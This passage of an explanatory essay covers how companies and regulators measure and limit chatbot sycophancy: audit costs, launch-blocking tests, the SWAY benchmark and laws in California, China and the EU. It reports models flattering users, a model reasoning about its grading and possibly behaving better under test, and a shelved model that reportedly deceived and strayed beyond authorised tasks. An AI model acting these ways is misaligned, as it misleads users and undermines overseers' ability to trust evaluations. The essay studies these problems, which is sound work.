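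If 5% of answers are wrong, reviewers must check about 168,000 answers in each test group to find about 8,400 wrong ones. At $5 a check, the two groups would cost about $1.7 million, whereas a test of return visits costs almost nothing extra.

The company can save money by looking only for larger changes. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 wrong answers per group, or 27,500 checks, but the test could then miss each rise in a series of 2-point rises. The company can also concentrate on subjects where errors are common. If 20% of answers are wrong, the original test needs 42,000 checks per group. Another AI model could do some of the checking, though it might share the assistant's mistakes.

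Even a perfect audit has to establish what the user did with the answer. A programmer who copies code into a project has clearly accepted it, but someone who reads an answer about a rash and closes the app leaves no record of whether they believed it.

A paid panel avoids most of these problems, because researchers can choose questions on which the assistant is known to be wrong and ask participants for their final answers. If each person sees 20 wrong answers, collecting 8,400 answers per group requires 420 people. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company would need 2.9 times as many people, or about 1,200 per group. Academic teams have run experiments of roughly this size, so a large company could afford one before each major update. The cost helps to explain why nobody measures over-reliance in every small A/B test, but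 it doesn't justify never measuring it. People who know they are in a study may check more carefully than usual, so the panel would be better for comparing versions than for estimating how much people over-rely on the assistant in daily life.

The acceptance rate alone would not capture the harm from a warmer version that simply makes more mistakes, so the guardrail should also include accepted errors per thousand answers.

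### Tests that can block a launch

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch. It said that imperfect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early test phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

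In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that its new models did much better on its own sycophancy tests. But the new models often failed to change course when Anthropic had them continue old conversations that had already gone wrong. Each company chooses its own tests, so the results can show whether its models have improved but can't be used to compare them with the other company's.

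*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), an outside comparison from April 2026, tested six models by adding a phrase such as "I think maybe it's A" to a question, then the opposite phrase, and comparing how often the model chose A. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. A score of 0 means the user's opinion made no difference, 0.3 means the model chose A twice as often when the user favoured it, and 1 means it chose A ten times as often.

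On quarrels from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. When the models judged which of two written answers was better, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average, 0.25, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35. Mistral's average is hard to interpret because it includes a score of 5.97. With 500 questions, a score that high is possible only if the model never chose A after the user argued against A, and its size then depends on a tiny constant that the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. On debate questions, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout both averaged about 0.65, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, which means it leaned slightly against the user.

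The scores behind these averages differ widely. On debate questions where the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.40, although it was the most resistant model when judging written answers. The models also gave one-word replies to questions with no agreed answer, so the scores don't show how the models behave in long conversations or whether people trust them. Anthropic has released newer models since.

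Bhalla and Gligorić also tried to reduce the problem with instructions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some but made others worse, including Llama. A longer procedure, in which the model considered what it would have said if the user had suggested the opposite, brought most scores close to zero. But it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.37 when users sounded certain, which means the model tended to contradict them, and this does not make it more accurate.

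A launch test is itself a proxy, so selecting on it can produce versions that pass without being better. Repeated attempts alone can cause this. If a sycophantic model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and engineers submit seven slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 52%. Training directly on the test questions would be worse. Using a pass mark reduces this problem compared with picking the highest-scoring version, because there is no advantage in scoring above the mark. Writing new questions for each launch also makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

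OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this problem for alignment tests in general, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It identifies which evaluations OpenAI built after training the model and warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings. It also discusses cases where the model reasoned about how it would be graded. A model that does this might behave better in tests than with users.

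OpenAI has acted on a failed test. In September 2026, it described a process in which alignment evaluations can block a model even from internal use. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

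The decision is good evidence that behaviour tests can now stop a commercially important launch, which they didn't do in April 2025. It is weaker evidence that they would stop one because of flattery. The reported faults were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which customers dislike and which can quickly embarrass a company. A sycophancy test, by contrast, has to block a model that users prefer, and OpenAI hasn't publicly described a case in which one did.

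### What the law reaches

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots that people treat as companions. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out that most of the rules rely on telling users they are talking to a machine. That is a weak remedy for flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-generated lowered people's trust in it without significantly reducing its influence.

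California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must follow a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required steps against features that encourage more engagement, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. The law therefore limits some effects of long conversations but still lets a company launch whichever version of its chatbot brings the most people back.

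China's interim measures on human-like AI services come closer to regulating the metric. They set emotional boundaries and require providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact, according to Help Net Security. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 forbade providers to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social life a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A ban on such design goals would cover a company that set out to make people dependent, but not one that just kept the versions with the most return visits. The duty to prevent overdependence therefore matters more for unplanned harm.

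The EU's AI Act restricts systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but that restriction doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters people in text. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone. A regulator would still have to show both significant harm and a technique that impaired people's ability to decide. Ordinary agreement with a user's mistake may not meet that standard.

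The EU's Digital Services Act goes further in regulating product design. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act because they were addictive. Changing a recommendation system means changing what it optimises, so this kind of enforcement can change the metric itself. But the Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it applies to a chatbot only to the extent that regulators treat it as one of these. In 2025, the Commission also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design more broadly.

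Lawsuits address only the effects of optimising for a metric, though the prospect of paying damages may lead a company to change its metrics. A rule could address the metrics directly by requiring companies to disclose which ones they use to decide what to launch, and to report how often users accept wrong answers. Regulators would then have to check the reported figures with their own panels of users, because a company that needed to report a low acceptance rate would have a reason to test users on questions where errors are easy to spot.
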